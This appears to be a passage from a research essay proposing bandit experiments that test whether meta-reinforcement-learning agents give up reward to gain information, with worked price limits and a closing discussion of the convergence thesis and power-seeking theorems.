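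In a direct test of sensitivity to time, the agent AdA scored the same on its first attempt whether it expected one attempt or eight. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also reports that an agent trained only on single attempts, which had no use for information afterward, did as well as AdA when AdA had one attempt. These results suggest that AdA gave up little or no reward on its first attempt in either condition, although the single-attempt agent may have been weaker for other reasons.

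A network trained on many prices and time limits could learn a separate habit for each. The best way to address this possibility is to test the agent on combinations that training left out. If it still responds correctly, it may be making an explicit comparison or using a very flexible set of habits. Telling these apart would require studying the inside of the network, but the prediction about what the agent will do next is the same either way.

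### An experiment that could separate the claims

A bandit similar to that of Wang and colleagues would be enough. Each trial has four pulls. A safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Of ten ordinary arms, one, chosen at random each trial, gives 1 and the rest give 0. A twelfth arm, the guide, shows which arm wins and gives $0.5-c$, where $c$ is the reward the agent gives up for the information by pulling the guide instead of the safe arm. The agent sees $c$ and the number of pulls before it starts.

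On the first pull, an ordinary arm has an expected reward of only 0.1, so the safe arm is the greedy choice and the guide sacrifices exactly $c$. An agent that has seen the number earns 1 instead of 0.5 on every later pull. With weight $w_t$ on pull $t$ and $N$ pulls in total, using the guide first beats playing safe when

$$w_1c<0.5\sum_{t=2}^{N}w_t.$$

If every pull counts, trying the ordinary arms blindly is never worthwhile in a trial of up to eight pulls, so the guide is the only sensible source of information. In a second condition, the guide displays a random number, and the agent knows this. These are the highest prices worth paying in a trial of four pulls:

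| Reward accounting | Guide names the winner | Guide shows a random number |
|---|---|---|
| Every pull counts | 1.5 | 0 |
| First pull counts half | 3 | 0 |
| First pull doesn't count | No limit | Never worth using |
| Only the last pull counts | No limit | Never worth using |
| Every pull counts, plus a payment of 1 for using the guide | 2.5 | 1 |

When early pulls are free, the random number is never worth using, because the agent could try an ordinary arm instead and might find the winning one. In the last row, the agent should give up as much as 1 in reward for a number it knows is useless. An agent rewarded directly for looking would differ in this way from one that looks in order to use the information later.

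Researchers should calculate these limits with the discount they use in training. With a factor of 0.9 per pull, the limit in the first row falls from 1.5 to about 1.22. An agent that refused a price of 1.4 would then be right, though its refusal would look like a mistake under the undiscounted totals.

One network can train on the first four rows, with an input that indicates which row applies. At test time, the researcher sets the price to 2 and changes only this input. An agent that responds to the accounting should ignore the guide when every pull counts and use it when the first pull doesn't. Because the network is the same in both cases, differences in architecture or training can't explain the change. The row with the extra payment needs its own network, since a habit learned from the payment could carry over to the other rows.

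The masking test in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* makes part of this comparison, but it uses two separately trained models. The reward also depends only on whether an answer is right, so there is no direct penalty for searching. Because the test measures only accuracy, it doesn't show whether the masked model gave up good early answers to learn more.

**Varying the value as well as the price.** The number of pulls changes how often the agent can use what it learns. If every pull counts, the highest price worth paying is 0.5 with two pulls, 1.5 with four and 3.5 with eight. The researcher can also make the guide less reliable. Suppose it names the winner with probability $q$ and otherwise names one of the losing arms. In a trial of four pulls, an agent that follows a correct number gains 1.5 over the remaining three, while one that follows a wrong number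 loses 0.5 and returns to the safe arm. The information is worth

$$1.5q-0.5(1-q)=2q-0.5,$$

or nothing if this is negative. A guide that is right half the time is worth 0.5, and one that is right a quarter of the time is worth nothing.

Results from language-model search suggest that recognising useless information may matter more than knowing the exact penalty for getting it. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) compared rules for deciding whether an agent should run a search when every token carries a penalty. At one penalty level, a rule based on how much the search was estimated to improve each answer gained 2.48 points over the best fixed choice. A rule based only on the estimated total penalty for each question gained 0.68, which could be chance, and a rule using both estimates gained 2.49. The estimates came from trial runs with known answers, which an agent in actual use wouldn't have, but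 they show why an experiment that varied only the penalty per token could miss most of what makes a decision to search good or bad.

For every first pull, the log should show how the expected reward of the chosen lever compares with the safe arm's 0.5. If using the guide lowers reward by 1 and an agent uses it in 80% of trials, the agent gives up an average of 0.8 in raw reward per trial, however the first pull is scored. The scored reduction is 0.8 if the first pull counts fully, 0.4 if it counts half and 0 if it doesn't count.

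Together, three of the test conditions can rule out several explanations. The table shows whether different kinds of agent would use the guide when every pull counts:

| Kind of agent | Correct number, price 1 | Correct number, price 2 | Random number, price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the price against later use | Yes | No | No |
| Always starts with the guide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Considers only immediate reward | No | No | No |
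| Uses posterior sampling | No | No | No |

Posterior sampling never uses the guide, just as it never took the revealing action in Russo and Van Roy's example. It would try the ordinary arms instead, unlike the agent that considers only immediate reward, which stays with the safe arm.

Training could still fail in the way Norman and Clune describe. Many training trials should therefore have a price of zero, so that the agent can learn what the number means before it has to give up anything for it. RL²'s results in Norman and Clune's bandits suggest this might work, but it would need testing. A temporary bonus like HyperX's is another option. Each setup also needs several training runs, since results can vary widely between runs.

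### New tasks and new goals

The simplest test of generality is to leave some trial lengths out of training. If it generalises, an agent trained on trials of two, four and eight pulls should give up to 2.5 in reward for information in a trial of six. A harder test would present the information in a new form, such as a map in a grid world.

AdA provides some of the best evidence that learned exploration carries over to new tasks. Given extra attempts, it improved on more than 80% of 1,000 test tasks whose combinations of goals and rules had not appeared in training. In many hand-designed tasks, it tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. Because the agent received a different goal in each task, these tests are closer than a bandit to the situation the convergence thesis describes. But the 1,000 test tasks came from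 the same generator as the training tasks. AdA also failed a hand-designed task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in training. In addition, the tests had no separate reward penalty for gathering information.

To test the thesis, the experiment would have to vary the goal while keeping the source of information the same. Suppose the arms give red or blue tokens, and each trial tells the agent which colour counts. One guide shows the best arm for both colours, another shows only the best red arm, and a third shows only the best blue arm. An agent that seeks information as a means should give up reward to use the first guide whatever its goal, but should do so for the red guide only when red tokens count. Training could leave out a third colour, green, to test whether the agent also gives up reward for a guide that serves a goal it has never had.

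The red and blue guides also illustrate a limit of the thesis. Neither is the better choice for every goal, so someone who didn't know the agent's goal couldn't predict which one the agent would buy. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves the general result that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, knowing that agents tend to seek power doesn't help predict what a particular agent will do. The paper also notes that existing theorems about power-seeking make fairly specific assumptions, in particular that the agent maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards over time. Meta-reinforcement learning makes much the same assumption under every accounting scheme, since each scheme only changes the weights in the sum.
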